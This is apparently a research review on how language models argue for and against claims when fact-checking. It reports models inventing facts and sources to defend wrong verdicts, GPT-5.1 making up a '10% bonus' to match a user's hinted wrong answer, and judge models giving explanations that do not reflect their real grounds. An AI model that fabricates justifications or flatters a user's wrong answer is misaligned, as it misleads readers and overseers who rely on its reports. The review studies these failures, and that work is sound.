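Some claims can be checked by deduction because they follow from the evidence or contradict it outright. Others need abduction, which means choosing the most plausible explanation when the evidence is incomplete. *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called RECV to compare the two.

One of their deductive examples is the claim that the Germanwings plane that crashed in the French Alps carried 148 passengers and crew. A report of 150 people on board refutes it. An abductive example is the claim that changes in Pluto's climate are probably seasonal. The evidence describes long seasons on Neptune but never mentions Pluto, so supporting the claim requires assuming that Pluto is like Neptune in this respect.

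If false claims need abduction more often than true ones, and LLMs are bad at abduction, then correct refutations will tend to be worse than correct defences. Both premises can be tested with RECV, which contains 500 claims from each of three sources. Nine PhD students labelled the type of reasoning. The error rates below are averages over Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with several prompts.

| Source | Error, deductive | Error, abductive | Supported claims needing abduction | Refuted claims needing abduction |
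|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (Wikipedia) | 10.3% | 32.0% | 11 of 283 (3.9%) | 18 of 217 (8.3%) |
| CLIMATE-FEVER (climate claims) | 15.6% | 48.6% | 88 of 357 (24.6%) | 14 of 143 (9.8%) |
| PHEMEPlus (social media rumours) | 20.1% | 44.7% | 22 of 358 (6.1%) | 14 of 142 (9.9%) |

The models were clearly worse at abduction, but false claims didn't need it much more often than true ones. In VitaminC and PHEMEPlus, the share of claims that needed abduction was about four percentage points higher among refuted claims. Given the difference in error rates, that would add only about one error per hundred refuted claims. In CLIMATE-FEVER, abduction was much more common among supported claims, so it would cause more errors for those claims instead.

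The benchmark may understate the problem. An argument from absence is abductive, because it treats the claim's falsity as the best explanation for why nothing has been written about it. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues left out claims labelled "unverified", which probably excluded many of the claims with nothing written about them. They also chose samples to include both types of reasoning, so the shares in the table aren't natural frequencies.

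In their rationales for abductive cases, the models tended to make unqualified assertions where the evidence justified only a hedged conclusion. On the climate claims, asking for a rationale before the verdict raised the average error rate on abductive cases by almost 15 percentage points. For GPT-4 with a simple prompt, the rate rose from 21% to 47%. Since 88 of those 102 abductive claims were supported, many of the added errors must have been on true claims. These models are now old, and a current one might well hedge better.

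### Consistency and the freedom to invent

True statements are consistent with one another, so someone defending one can add further facts without creating contradictions, while someone defending a false claim has to explain away the facts that conflict with it. To argue that Marlow Bay closed all its libraries, for example, a model has to explain away eight surviving branches and a central library that has just extended its hours. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, list this among several reasons to expect a truth advantage, meaning that arguments for true claims are more persuasive than arguments for false ones. True explanations also agree with existing observations and make accurate predictions. Human reasoning may have evolved to catch misleading claims, and pooling many people's judgements can cancel out individual errors.

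They then give the opposing argument, that a liar has more freedom than someone telling the truth, who has to work with the facts. A liar can start from false premises or draw an invalid conclusion from true ones, and so can choose whatever story the audience finds intuitive or comforting. Their example is young-earth creationism, which may be easier to grasp than natural selection, may meet a need for meaning and is hard to abandon in communities where most people accept it. They suggest that a good enough search could find "supernormal arguments", which exploit people's sense of plausibility as sugar exploits a taste for ripe fruit.

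Experiments haven't yet shown which of these explanations is right. Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after hearing two human experts debate, and 74% of the time after hearing a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues found a similar advantage for debate when the debaters were LLMs. But as Jones and Bergen point out, Khan's debaters could produce verified quotes from a source text, which may have favored the debater arguing for the right answer.

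The two arguments apply to fact-checking rationales under different conditions. A model that has to cite supplied passages can't make up a council report, so the need for consistency should put the wrong side at a disadvantage. A model writing from memory can invent one, as Proma's results suggest it might, and the disadvantage could disappear. The amount of patching needed also depends on the claim. Changing 150 passengers to 148 conflicts with almost no other facts, while inventing a Supreme Court ruling conflicts with many.

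Consistency would mainly produce *c*. Denying a true claim consistently is as hard as defending a false one, so there's no obvious reason why consistency should favour texts that argue "true".

### A general lean towards "true" or "false"

Models may favour one answer. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) asked eight LLMs to classify 200 hotel reviews as honest or deceptive under each of three prompts, which produced 4,800 judgements. Half of the reviews were honest, so a model with no lean would call 50% of them truthful. The share that models called truthful, known as truth-bias, averaged 71% for models without built-in step-by-step reasoning and 59% for reasoning models across the three main pairs of models.

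GPT-4.1 recognised 98% of honest reviews but only 16% of deceptive ones, mostly because it called 91% of all the reviews truthful. Labelling a random 91% of the reviews truthful would get about 91% of the honest ones and 9% of the deceptive ones right, so GPT-4.1 did only about 7 points better than chance on each.

Changing the prompt can also easily shift how often a model judges text truthful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 66.5% of reviews truthful under a neutral prompt, but 29% under one that mentioned possible deception. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), the share judged truthful ranged from 32% to 88% depending on which theory of deception the researchers gave the models, while accuracy stayed between 51% and 59%.

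Judging whether a hotel review is honest, without evidence, is different from judging whether a claim is factually true. When models check a statement against a supplied text, they often lean the other way, towards "False". Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, tested models on pairs of statements that carry the same information but point in opposite factual directions. The models favoured "False" and were more overconfident when they gave that answer. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models leaned towards the word "no" regardless of what it implied, so wording may explain part of the lean towards "False".

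Fact-checking results are just as mixed. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that models predict "refutes" too often on AVeriTeC. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" for 34% of supported scientific claims. Mistral made the opposite mistake, labelling 57 of 152 contradicted claims "supported", compared with two for Qwen3. Other parts of a system can also bias verdicts. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) reports that refuting language swayed one diffusion model (a type that fills in masked words rather than writing from left to right) more than supporting language did. Over-verification also pushes verdicts towards "false".

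It's therefore hard to predict even the sign of *t* without knowing the model, the prompt and the task. A lean in *choosing* verdicts also may not affect how well a model *argues* for them. If a lean towards "true" explains part of the L-Defense gap, it should persist when a claim is reworded to say the opposite. The claims "Marlow Bay closed its pool" and "Marlow Bay kept its pool open" could test this. If the text arguing "true" wins for both, there is a lean, but if the text saying that the pool closed wins for both, the cause lies in the content.

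### What the judge already knows

The judge model could also create a gap by itself, for example if it has memorized details of the lion attack. The explanations so far assume that the texts really differ, or at least that the judge scores them fairly.

LLMs sometimes rely on what they know instead of assessing what they were asked to. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) asked models whether writers were being honest, and the models relied heavily on whether the statements were factually plausible, even though people can be sincerely wrong. An LLM judging whether an argument is sound could similarly rely on whether its conclusion seems true.

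The judge's memory is unlikely to be the full explanation. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi) reports that showing a judge model the reasoning behind an answer substantially changes its judgement, with clear differences between weaker and stronger judges. If only memory mattered, seeing the reasoning would make no difference. Some flaws, like the bad inference in the Pelosi rationale, are also visible without any knowledge of the case.

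Researchers could learn more with little extra work by asking the judge for its own verdict on each claim before it sees any rationale, then splitting the existing ratings by whether that verdict was correct. If the judge's knowledge creates the gap, the rationale for the wrong verdict should be rated higher on claims the judge got wrong. This test wouldn't fully separate the effect of the judge's knowledge from that of the writer's belief when similar models do both jobs, as in the original study.

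### An experiment to separate the causes

With real claims, the causes occur together. A true event that made the news has left direct records, appears often in the training data and is familiar to both the writer and the judge. Separating the causes requires invented claims and a baseline in which true claims have none of these advantages.

The earlier example of the fictional pool has two opposite claims, that it closed in 2023 and that it stayed open all year. The researchers toss a coin to decide which is true. They then write evidence in which each passage suggesting that the pool closed is matched by one suggesting that it stayed open, with the same length, directness and kind of source. An LLM writes one rationale for each claim and one against it. Judges who know nothing about the town read both rationales about one claim, without seeing the evidence, and choose the better-argued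 one.

Under these conditions *c* has to be zero, because nothing in the evidence or in anyone's memory reflects the coin toss. If the correct side still wins by more than chance allows, the design has a leak. If texts arguing "true" win for both claims, that is the general lean. The researchers can then change one thing at a time:

| Change to the matched design | Cause under test | Result that would support it |
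|---|---|---|
| A closure leaves a direct report, but staying open leaves only silence | Evidence | Refuting a false claim of closure becomes harder than defending a true one |
| One side's passages require an inference, while the other side's state the point outright | Type of reasoning | The side that needs the inference loses, whether it argues "true" or "false" |
| The passages for what really happened fit together, and the others clash over dates and names | Consistency | The correct side wins, but by less if the model may invent facts |
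| The writer gets extra training on background details that help one side, without being told the outcome | Training data | That side's texts improve, although the writer's own verdict hasn't changed |
| The writer gets extra training on the bare statement that the pool closed | The model's belief | Texts arguing for closure improve, even when the pool stayed open |
| The judges learn the outcome before they read | The judge's knowledge | The correct side wins with exactly the same texts |

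The two changes to the writer's training need the most care, because a model trained on text about a broken boiler and a cancelled repair budget may infer that the pool closed. The researchers would have to ask the model for a verdict without evidence, as Sun and colleagues did, and discard the cases where its answer had changed.

The experiment would be fairly large but not impractical. Detecting a 60:40 preference with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 200 independent pairs for each row of the table, and a 55:45 preference takes nearly 800. The pairs have to come from different invented events, since 200 rationales about the same swimming pool would mostly repeat one another. It would also make sense to give the same writers and judges a batch of real Snopes claims. If the effects measured on invented towns add up to much less than the gap on real claims, something is missing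 from the list of seven.

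## What goes wrong in the rationales themselves?

An average score doesn't show what kind of mistake a rationale contains. One system might correctly label the Marlow Bay claim "refuted" but give a false reason, that the town never had a library. Another might wrongly label the claim "supported" and defend that verdict fluently by citing a council vote that never took place. A third might be heading for "refuted", write that the council "confirms library closures", and switch to "supported" because of that sentence, so that the rationale itself causes the wrong verdict.

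### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

For *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue had GPT-4o and GLM-4 write news stories from prompts that contained a deliberate error in the event, the people, the place or the time. They split the stories into 1,337 claims, 268 true and 1,069 false. Both models judged every claim, and the researchers checked the verdicts and reasons by hand. One false claim dated Aryna Sabalenka's win in the 2024 Australian Open final to January 20 instead of January 27. A model that rejected this claim by saying that Sabalenka lost would be right for the wrong reason.

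Almost all the correct verdicts with incorrect reasoning were on false claims. With the models' randomness set to zero, the reasoning was incorrect for 81 of 920 correct verdicts on false claims (8.8%) and 3 of 459 on true claims (0.7%), so the larger number of false claims doesn't explain the difference. However, the claims come from only about 90 stories, and 66 of the 84 cases concern stories that GLM-4 wrote, so a few odd stories may have inflated the rate for false claims.

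The likely reason is that a model can confirm a true claim by more or less repeating it, but to refute a false one properly, it has to find the detail that is wrong. A claim about a tennis final, for example, could be wrong about the date, the court, either player or the score. This would also fit the lower ratings for correct refutations in the L-Defense study.

The models were more accurate on true claims mostly because they gave a verdict on them more often. In the same counts, they gave no verdict in 54% of judgements on false claims and 12% of those on true ones. They gave wrong verdicts at nearly the same rate on both kinds, about 2.6%.

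Yao and colleagues also gave GPT-4o Google search results for the 697 claims from its own stories. The share of claims without a verdict dropped from 45% to 16%, but wrong verdicts rose from 4.7% to 13%. Right verdicts with wrong reasoning rose from five to 11. In six of those 11 cases the search had returned nothing, and in four it had returned irrelevant pages. In the remaining case, GPT-4o had relevant evidence but failed to reason from it correctly. The researchers suspect that the lack of search results prompted GPT-4o to guess "false". Such a guess infers that a claim is false from a lack of evidence, but it would usually be correct when three quarters of the claims are false.

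Newer models also reach the right verdicts for bad reasons. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) reused the 84 false claims that misrepresent genuine scientific studies. They gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B either the full study or selected passages, with either a short prompt or a detailed one that explained how to check the claim. In another condition, the models answered from memory. The table shows how often each model labelled the claims "incorrect", averaged over three runs.

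| Model | Memory only | Full study, short prompt | Full study, detailed prompt | Passages, short prompt | Passages, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 32.5% | 74.6% | 42.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 31.7% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 19.8% | 44.6% | 34.5% | 48.0% |

With the full study, the detailed prompt more than doubled GPT-5's rate. Most of the gain came from claims it had previously labelled "not enough information", whose share fell from 47% to 10%. The share it accepted as correct fell only from 21% to 16%, so the prompt seems mainly to have made GPT-5 more willing to give a verdict. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted slightly more of the false claims with the detailed prompt (39%) than with the short one (32%).

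All three models did best when they weren't given the study. A misrepresented paper usually contains wording close to the claim, which may be enough to make a model accept the claim. But the comparison overstates how well the models do from memory. Expert reviews of these claims are on the web, so the models may have trained on them. Every claim is also false, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would score 100%.

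The researchers took explanations with the right verdict from the full-study, detailed-prompt condition and turned them into graphs. Each path in a graph leads from the claim through the study's context and findings to a premise that exposes the misrepresentation, and ends in a named fallacy, such as hasty generalisation. A path counted as matching the human expert's if it ended in the same fallacy and judge models found the steps similar in meaning. A path that didn't match could still pass if the study supported every step and the judges rated the path fully relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict. For example, the expert's only objection to a claim about hydroxychloroquine was that it made a hasty generalisation. The model raised the same objection and added that the claim left out relevant evidence, and the added path passed.

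Only 19% of GPT-5's 158 paths matched the expert's, as did 12% of Claude Opus 4.7's 84 and 10% of Qwen3's 127. Most of the others were valid alternatives, but 18% of GPT-5's paths, 13% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 20% of Qwen3's failed altogether, even though all of these explanations had the right verdict. For each model, more than half of the failed paths were grounded in the study but didn't give enough reason to reject the claim, so a check for groundedness alone would have missed them.

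These failure rates could easily be too low. In a first round of checks, 40% of Qwen3's paths appeared to contain something the study didn't support. That figure fell to 9% after one of the researchers, who could see which model had written each path, rechecked them. The three models under test also served as the judges.

Most evaluations would miss these flaws because they score only the verdict. *FACT-AUDIT* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2025) scored the verdict and rationale together for 13 models. LLM agents wrote the test claims, added new claims to probe each model's weak spots, and graded the answers from 1 to 10. Answers with a poor verdict or a poor justification got a grade of 3 or less, which counted as a failure. GPT-4o failed least often, on 12.0% of claims, and on 3.6% of claims its verdict was right but its justification was poor.

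The ranking of models can change when justifications count. Gemma 2 9B failed on 39.7% of claims, with wrong verdicts on 12.9% and right verdicts but poor justifications on 26.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on only 24.3%, but it gave wrong verdicts on 18.4% and failed on the justification alone on 6.0%. On verdicts alone, the much smaller Gemma would look like the better fact-checker. The comparison is rough, since the agents tailored the claims to each model. Evidence also helped with justifications. Llama 3.1 8B gave a right verdict with a poor justification for 22.9% of claims without evidence and 13.3% with it.

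However, a "poor" justification in *FACT-AUDIT* isn't necessarily harmful. In the example Lin and colleagues print, GPT-4o correctly accepts that bamboo can grow 35 inches in a day but converts this to 91 centimetres instead of about 89, an error that would still leave readers with the right idea of how fast bamboo grows.

### A fluent defence of the wrong verdict

When the verdict is wrong, the most common flaw in the explanation seems to be that the model makes things up. In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,000 explanations from 11 models for real and false Chinese news claims. Annotators compared them with the fact-checkers' evidence and found 4,891 flawed explanations, of which 4,463 came with wrong verdicts and 428 with right ones.

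| Type of flaw | With a wrong verdict | With a right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Invents facts or sources | 1,571 (35%) | 132 (31%) |
| Gets real facts wrong | 1,269 (28%) | 71 (17%) |
| Generalises too broadly | 658 (15%) | 58 (14%) |
| Too vague or cautious to help | 424 (10%) | 27 (6%) |
| Misreads the claim or its context | 294 (7%) | 68 (16%) |
| Contradicts itself | 242 (5%) | 72 (17%) |
| Ignores the instructions | 5 (0.1%) | 0 |

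One of the false claims was that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. The police had found that no such case had occurred, but a model replied that the claim was "not a rumor", cited a police report on the killer's resentment, and added that the local government had confirmed the 12 victims.

The rationale about Nancy Pelosi and the Supreme Court drew a bad conclusion from statements that were probably true. In the Jilin rationale, the conclusion follows well enough from the statements, but the statements are false, and a reader has to look up the police report to find that out. Misreadings and self-contradictions, which are easier to spot on the page, make up 33% of the flaws in rationales for right verdicts but only 12% of those in rationales for wrong ones. Some of that difference may arise because the annotators probably looked harder for factual errors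 when they knew the verdict was wrong.

The wording of a claim may encourage a model to invent facts. Guo and colleagues took claims that had caused errors and rephrased them as questions. GPT-4o then invented facts in only 14% of its answers, and more often reasoned properly or admitted that it didn't know.

In *CANDY*, the models chose their own verdicts, so ignorance of the subject could explain both the wrong verdict and the bad text. Jacob Devasier separated the two in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* by inserting the wrong verdict directly into the answer of LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. This model can fill in the words of its answer in any order, so a researcher can set the verdict and let the model write the rationale around it. Unlike in assigned-verdict generation, nobody tells the model to argue for the verdict, which appears in its answer as if the model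 had chosen it.

The claims came from AVeriTeC, with "supported" and "refuted" as the only labels, and LLaDA could see the evidence that human fact-checkers had collected. In 44% of cases it wrote a rationale that contradicted the inserted verdict and supported the right one. In the other 56% it defended the wrong verdict, through logical errors (37% of all cases), invented facts (13%) or in other ways (6%). Another LLM, Qwen3-30B-A3B, sorted the rationales into categories that Devasier had drawn up after reading about 50 of them.

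One false claim was that the UN had removed Jammu and Kashmir from a list of unresolved disputes. According to the evidence, the region had never been on the Security Council's agenda. LLaDA's rationale presented this as proof that the UN had removed it, confusing removal from a list with never having been on it. Another claim correctly gave October 26, 2020 as the date of Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The evidence contained no date, but LLaDA's rationale wrongly changed the claim's date to September 26. The first mistake is obvious to anyone who reads the evidence, but the second looks like a correction a careful fact-checker would make.

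The 44% in which LLaDA contradicted the inserted verdict are less dangerous to readers. A text that argues for "true" under the label "false" is confusing, but readers can see the mismatch.

A more capable model can write a more convincing justification for a wrong answer. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) describes GPT-5.1 working out how many stories three siblings had written. It correctly reached 360, but the user had hinted at 396. GPT-5.1 wrote that the difference was exactly 10% and that the problem "likely implies a 10% bonus for exceeding weekly quota", then answered 396. This is only one example, and it concerns arithmetic, but the correct working in the first three steps makes the invented bonus seem more plausible than it would on its own.

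### When the rationale overturns a good verdict

By default, LLaDA settles on a verdict within the first few steps, well before it has finished the rationale, even when the prompt asks for the rationale first. In a second experiment, Devasier kept the verdict blank until the model had filled in a set share of the rationale. Accuracy was 86.2% without a delay and 86.6% when the model had to complete a quarter of the rationale first. It fell to 79.2% at half, 73.8% at three quarters and 71.9% at 90%. The shortest delay probably didn't reduce accuracy because the opening part of the output is mostly formatting.

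Step-by-step records show that LLaDA often reached the right verdict early, then abandoned it as the text grew. Devasier calls this refinement drift. Once the rationale contains a small error, the model conditions on it and builds on it in later text, until the rationale influences the verdict more than the evidence does.

The delay could also have hurt accuracy simply by making the model work in an unnatural order. Devasier therefore tried the reverse, giving LLaDA a finished rationale and letting it fill in only the verdict. To keep the rationales from giving the answer away, Devasier masked words and phrases such as "true", "refuted" and "no evidence". LLaDA was right 57.3% of the time with rationales it had written for wrong verdicts, and 97.1% of the time with AVeriTeC's human-written rationales.

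These results make it hard to call a rationale simply faithful or unfaithful. When LLaDA works freely, it produces the verdict before the rationale, so the rationale can't have led to the verdict. But the same kind of text can determine the verdict when the model has to read it first.

Accuracy with the corrupted rationales was 17.2% on supported claims and 73.4% on refuted ones. These figures also reveal the mix of claims. If *s* is the share of supported claims, then

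57.3 = 17.2*s* + 73.4(1 − *s*)

which gives an *s* of about 0.29. A program that always answered "refuted" would therefore score about 71%. After writing 90% of its rationale, LLaDA did hardly any better than that, and with the corrupted rationales it did much worse.

### Why true claims suffered most

The corrupted rationales were written by LLaDA to justify the wrong verdict, "false" for a true claim and "true" for a false one. The final verdict nearly always changed to match a rationale written for "false", but usually did not change to match one written for "true". The corruption therefore did more damage on true claims, whereas false claims should have suffered more if the case for "true" were always stronger.

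Devasier gives three reasons for the difference between true and false claims. Masking removes more information from supporting texts, because a refutation still contains words like "hoax" or "satire", while "confirmed" means little without the words around it. Refutations also tend to be blunt, whereas support is often hedged, as in "evidence suggests". When the signal is weak, the model seems to default to the assumption that claims under scrutiny are usually false.

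As further support, Devasier reports that LLaDA followed rationales for "refuted" 85.6% of the time and those for "supported" only 26.6% of the time. But the second figure is 100% minus the accuracy on refuted claims (100 − 73.4 = 26.6), so it isn't independent evidence.

Masking can't be the whole explanation, the results with human-written rationales suggest, because LLaDA made errors on only 2.9% of claims when it used them. Even if all those errors were on supported claims, it would still have been right on about 90% of them (1 − 2.9/28.6). Assuming the human texts were masked in the same way, a good supporting text still works after masking. LLaDA's own supporting texts were probably weaker even before masking, since it had to defend false claims against the evidence.

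It would also help to know how the 44% of rationales that contradicted the inserted verdict divide between true and false claims. LLaDA may often have argued against false claims when the inserted verdict was "true", but argued against true claims as instructed when it was "false". Many of the texts written for "true" would then have argued for "false", and part of the gap would come from what LLaDA wrote, not from how it responded to the text. Replacing the rationale with neutral filler would show how much LLaDA leans towards "false" without one. If it still answered "refuted" for most claims, the texts written for "true" had little effect either way.

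These results are consistent with the L-Defense ratings, which measured how good ChatGPT judged a text to be, not whether the text changed a verdict. ChatGPT rated attacks on true claims and defences of false ones about equally, but the attacks had far more effect on LLaDA. In the earlier notation, the bonus *t* for arguing "true" was positive for ChatGPT's ratings and appears to be negative for LLaDA's verdicts. An automated fact-checker with LLaDA's bias would cause harm mostly by labelling accurate statements false.

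### Judge models make up reasons too

Judge models also write rationales for their scores and choices. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether those rationales change when only an irrelevant label changes. Five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. In most tests, the same LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was much better. The researchers labelled one as written by an LLM and the other as written by a traditional program, then swapped the labels, replaced them with meaningless ones or removed them.

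Swapping the labels barely shifted the judges' choices towards the summary favoured by the false label, at least with a simple prompt. Their explanations changed even when their choices did not. In about 43% of such cases, Mistral-7B's explanation fitted the label it was given, compared with 25–35% for Llama 3.1 8B and 10% or less for the other three.

The researchers also report that the explanations changed by an average of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). These averages are hard to take literally, because two explanations of the same choice shouldn't be near opposites. The formula is (1 − cos)/2, where cos measures how similar two texts are in meaning, so a change of 0.78 would require a similarity of −0.56. The numbers may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure the paper also defines.

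Asking the judges to consider more criteria didn't reduce their bias towards length. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, judges with a simple prompt chose it 4 to 11 percentage points more often. Judges who had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding chose it 9 to 14 points more often. The criteria seem to have given them more ways to justify a preference for length. The increase was at most 2 points when the judges had to write notes with quoted evidence before stating a preference.

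Tapwal and colleagues studied only summaries and give no confidence intervals. Still, a judge that rates fact-checking rationales could be influenced in a similar way, because the verdict in each text can act as a label. Asking the judge to explain its score wouldn't reveal this influence, since the explanation may come from the same process as the score.

### How far one small model can be trusted

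Devasier tested LLaDA-8B because it was the only strong diffusion model of its size, and warns that other models, including larger ones, may behave differently. The rationales were only about 48 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and each result comes from a single run.

The harm from delaying the verdict is probably the hardest result to generalize to other models. Devasier also tested both orders on two ordinary models, which write from left to right. Putting the rationale before the verdict raised accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and lowered it from 89.5% to 88.0% for Qwen3-8B. LLaDA improved from 86.2% to 89.0% when the prompt only asked for the rationale first. So writing the reasons first isn't harmful in general, and the harm appeared when LLaDA couldn't settle on a verdict at the point where it normally would.

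A bad rationale can overturn a correct answer even in a larger and newer model. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions that it otherwise got right about 99% of the time. A note before the question named a wrong option and added a false argument, which Claude Opus 5.5 had written to be as persuasive as possible. The error rate rose from about 1% to 67%. The same note without the argument raised it to only about 14%. When Ni replaced the argument with everyday sentences of similar length, the error rate was slightly lower than with the bare note, so the additional errors came from the argument rather than the extra text.

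A rationale can also make a model less likely to correct a wrong answer. When Qwen3.5-27B got harder questions wrong, a brief note with the right answer corrected 80% of the errors. When the model's earlier reasoning was still in view, the same note corrected only 23%. Adding a sound argument to the note raised this to 71%.

These experiments tested exam questions and outside advice, not fact-checks with retrieved evidence. Models also differ widely in how easily such advice changes their answers. Ni cites a comparison by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A figure like LLaDA's 57.3% therefore can't be generalized to other models.

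Built-in reasoning may not help with every weakness of this kind. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B with step-by-step reasoning on and off. In both modes, the models responded to whether a source sounded methodical but overlooked whether its numbers were valid.

Larger models seem to write better rationales on average. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, had Llama 3 models of several sizes check 17,856 PolitiFact claims. They scored the justifications with TIGERScore, a model that deducts between half a point and five points for each error it finds, so a perfect score is 0. With five possible verdicts, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged −4.0 without evidence and −3.1 with it, while the newest 70-billion-parameter model averaged −2.4 and −1.7. LLaDA's results may therefore exaggerate how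 often a larger model would write a bad rationale. They don't show how much harm each bad rationale would do, or how well a larger model would score on what Zhu and colleagues call error verifiability.

The difference between true and false claims is the finding least certain to generalise, because it depends so much on LLaDA's tendency to favour "false". Other models can favour "true", as Mistral did on scientific claims. With such a model, bad rationales might do most of their damage on false claims instead.

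## Do readers notice when the case is weak?

In the L-Defense study, ChatGPT mostly gave wrong-side rationales lower marks than correct-side ones. This protects readers only if they also find the wrong-side rationales less convincing. They may not, because a rationale can seem strong even when its statements are false or don't support the verdict. For example, the defence of the Marlow Bay claim that left out the number of branches is weak, but readers may still find it convincing.

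Some of the relevant experiments used written explanations of fact-checking verdicts, while others used conversations in which a chatbot or a person tried to change somebody's mind. A persuader in a conversation can answer objections, so the results from conversations may not apply to written explanations.

### One explanation and nothing to check it against

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test with written explanations. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset of statements based on Wikipedia that contributors had written to fool other people. One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a third saw an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages, a fourth saw both the passages and the explanation,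 and a fifth saw a pair of explanations arguing for opposite verdicts. For the single explanations, GPT-3.5 chose the verdict and was right on 78% of the claims.

The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly.

| What people saw | GPT-3.5's verdict was right | GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
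| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two opposed explanations | 73% | 56% |

Across all claims, people were about as accurate with an explanation (74%) as with passages (73%), and both groups were more accurate than people who saw only the claim (59%). People with explanations were also much faster, taking 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than chance.

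Wrong explanations may still have been less persuasive than right ones, but the difference could easily be chance. When GPT-3.5's verdict was right, 61% of people reached the same verdict without seeing it, and 87% agreed with it after reading the explanation, a gain of 26 points. When the verdict was wrong, agreement rose only 14 points, from 51% to 65%. With 16 people per group, the standard error of the 12-point difference between these gains is about 9 points.

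The participants also wrote down how they had decided. When they rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. One claim, written in flowery language, was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called this false, then wrote that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One reader said that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. People who believed the explanations often said that they looked convincing, especially with quotes, or that they knew nothing about the subject and so trusted ChatGPT. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones.

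Rationales for wrong verdicts are rarely self-contradictory. Invented facts and factual errors were far more common in the explanations that Guo and colleagues collected.

GPT-3.5 is now very old. A newer model would be right more often, but it would probably contradict itself less, so readers would lose the clue they relied on most. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) still cites this experiment as evidence that convincing but wrong explanations are a risk to readers.

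Readers may have doubts that they don't act on. *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* reports that wrong LLM labels misled crowdworkers, but the workers were less confident when relying on the LLM led them to a mistake. After seeing an LLM's output, they also tended to overestimate how true statements were. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, by contrast, people were fairly confident even in their wrong judgements, at over 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

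An accurate model doesn't necessarily make readers more accurate. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people an LLM's fact-checks of political headlines. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but people didn't become significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. DeVerna cautions in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* that the experiment used a single response per headline from a version of ChatGPT that was already outdated.

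### Evidence beside the explanation

In the study by Si and colleagues, people still did poorly on claims with wrong explanations when they were also given the passages. They were right on 43% of these claims, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. Those who had both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the passages, and when they overruled a wrong explanation, they mostly (63.5%) relied on the passages. The groups were small, so the 11-point difference may be chance, but there is no sign that adding the explanation helped people catch its errors.

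This doesn't mean that passages are always the better choice. Let *p* be the share of claims on which the model is right. If the rates in the table held for other models, a single explanation would beat passages on average when

0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) > 0.79*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*)

which is when *p* is above about 0.70. A very accurate model could therefore make readers more accurate overall, even though they would accept most of its mistakes. The rates might not hold, since the mistakes a better model still makes could be harder to spot.

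*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar danger in a task like fact-checking. Participants checked facts, such as where a study took place, that an LLM had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were deliberately wrong. Some participants had the whole article, some had its three most relevant paragraphs, and some had only an LLM's justification.

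The researchers had told the LLM to justify every answer, right or wrong, which is a form of assigned-verdict generation. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those texts. Even so, people shown justifications accepted more answers and were less likely to detect errors. People shown the three paragraphs were about as accurate as those shown the whole article, and faster. Some preliminary evidence suggested that the justifications did more harm when the answers were complex.

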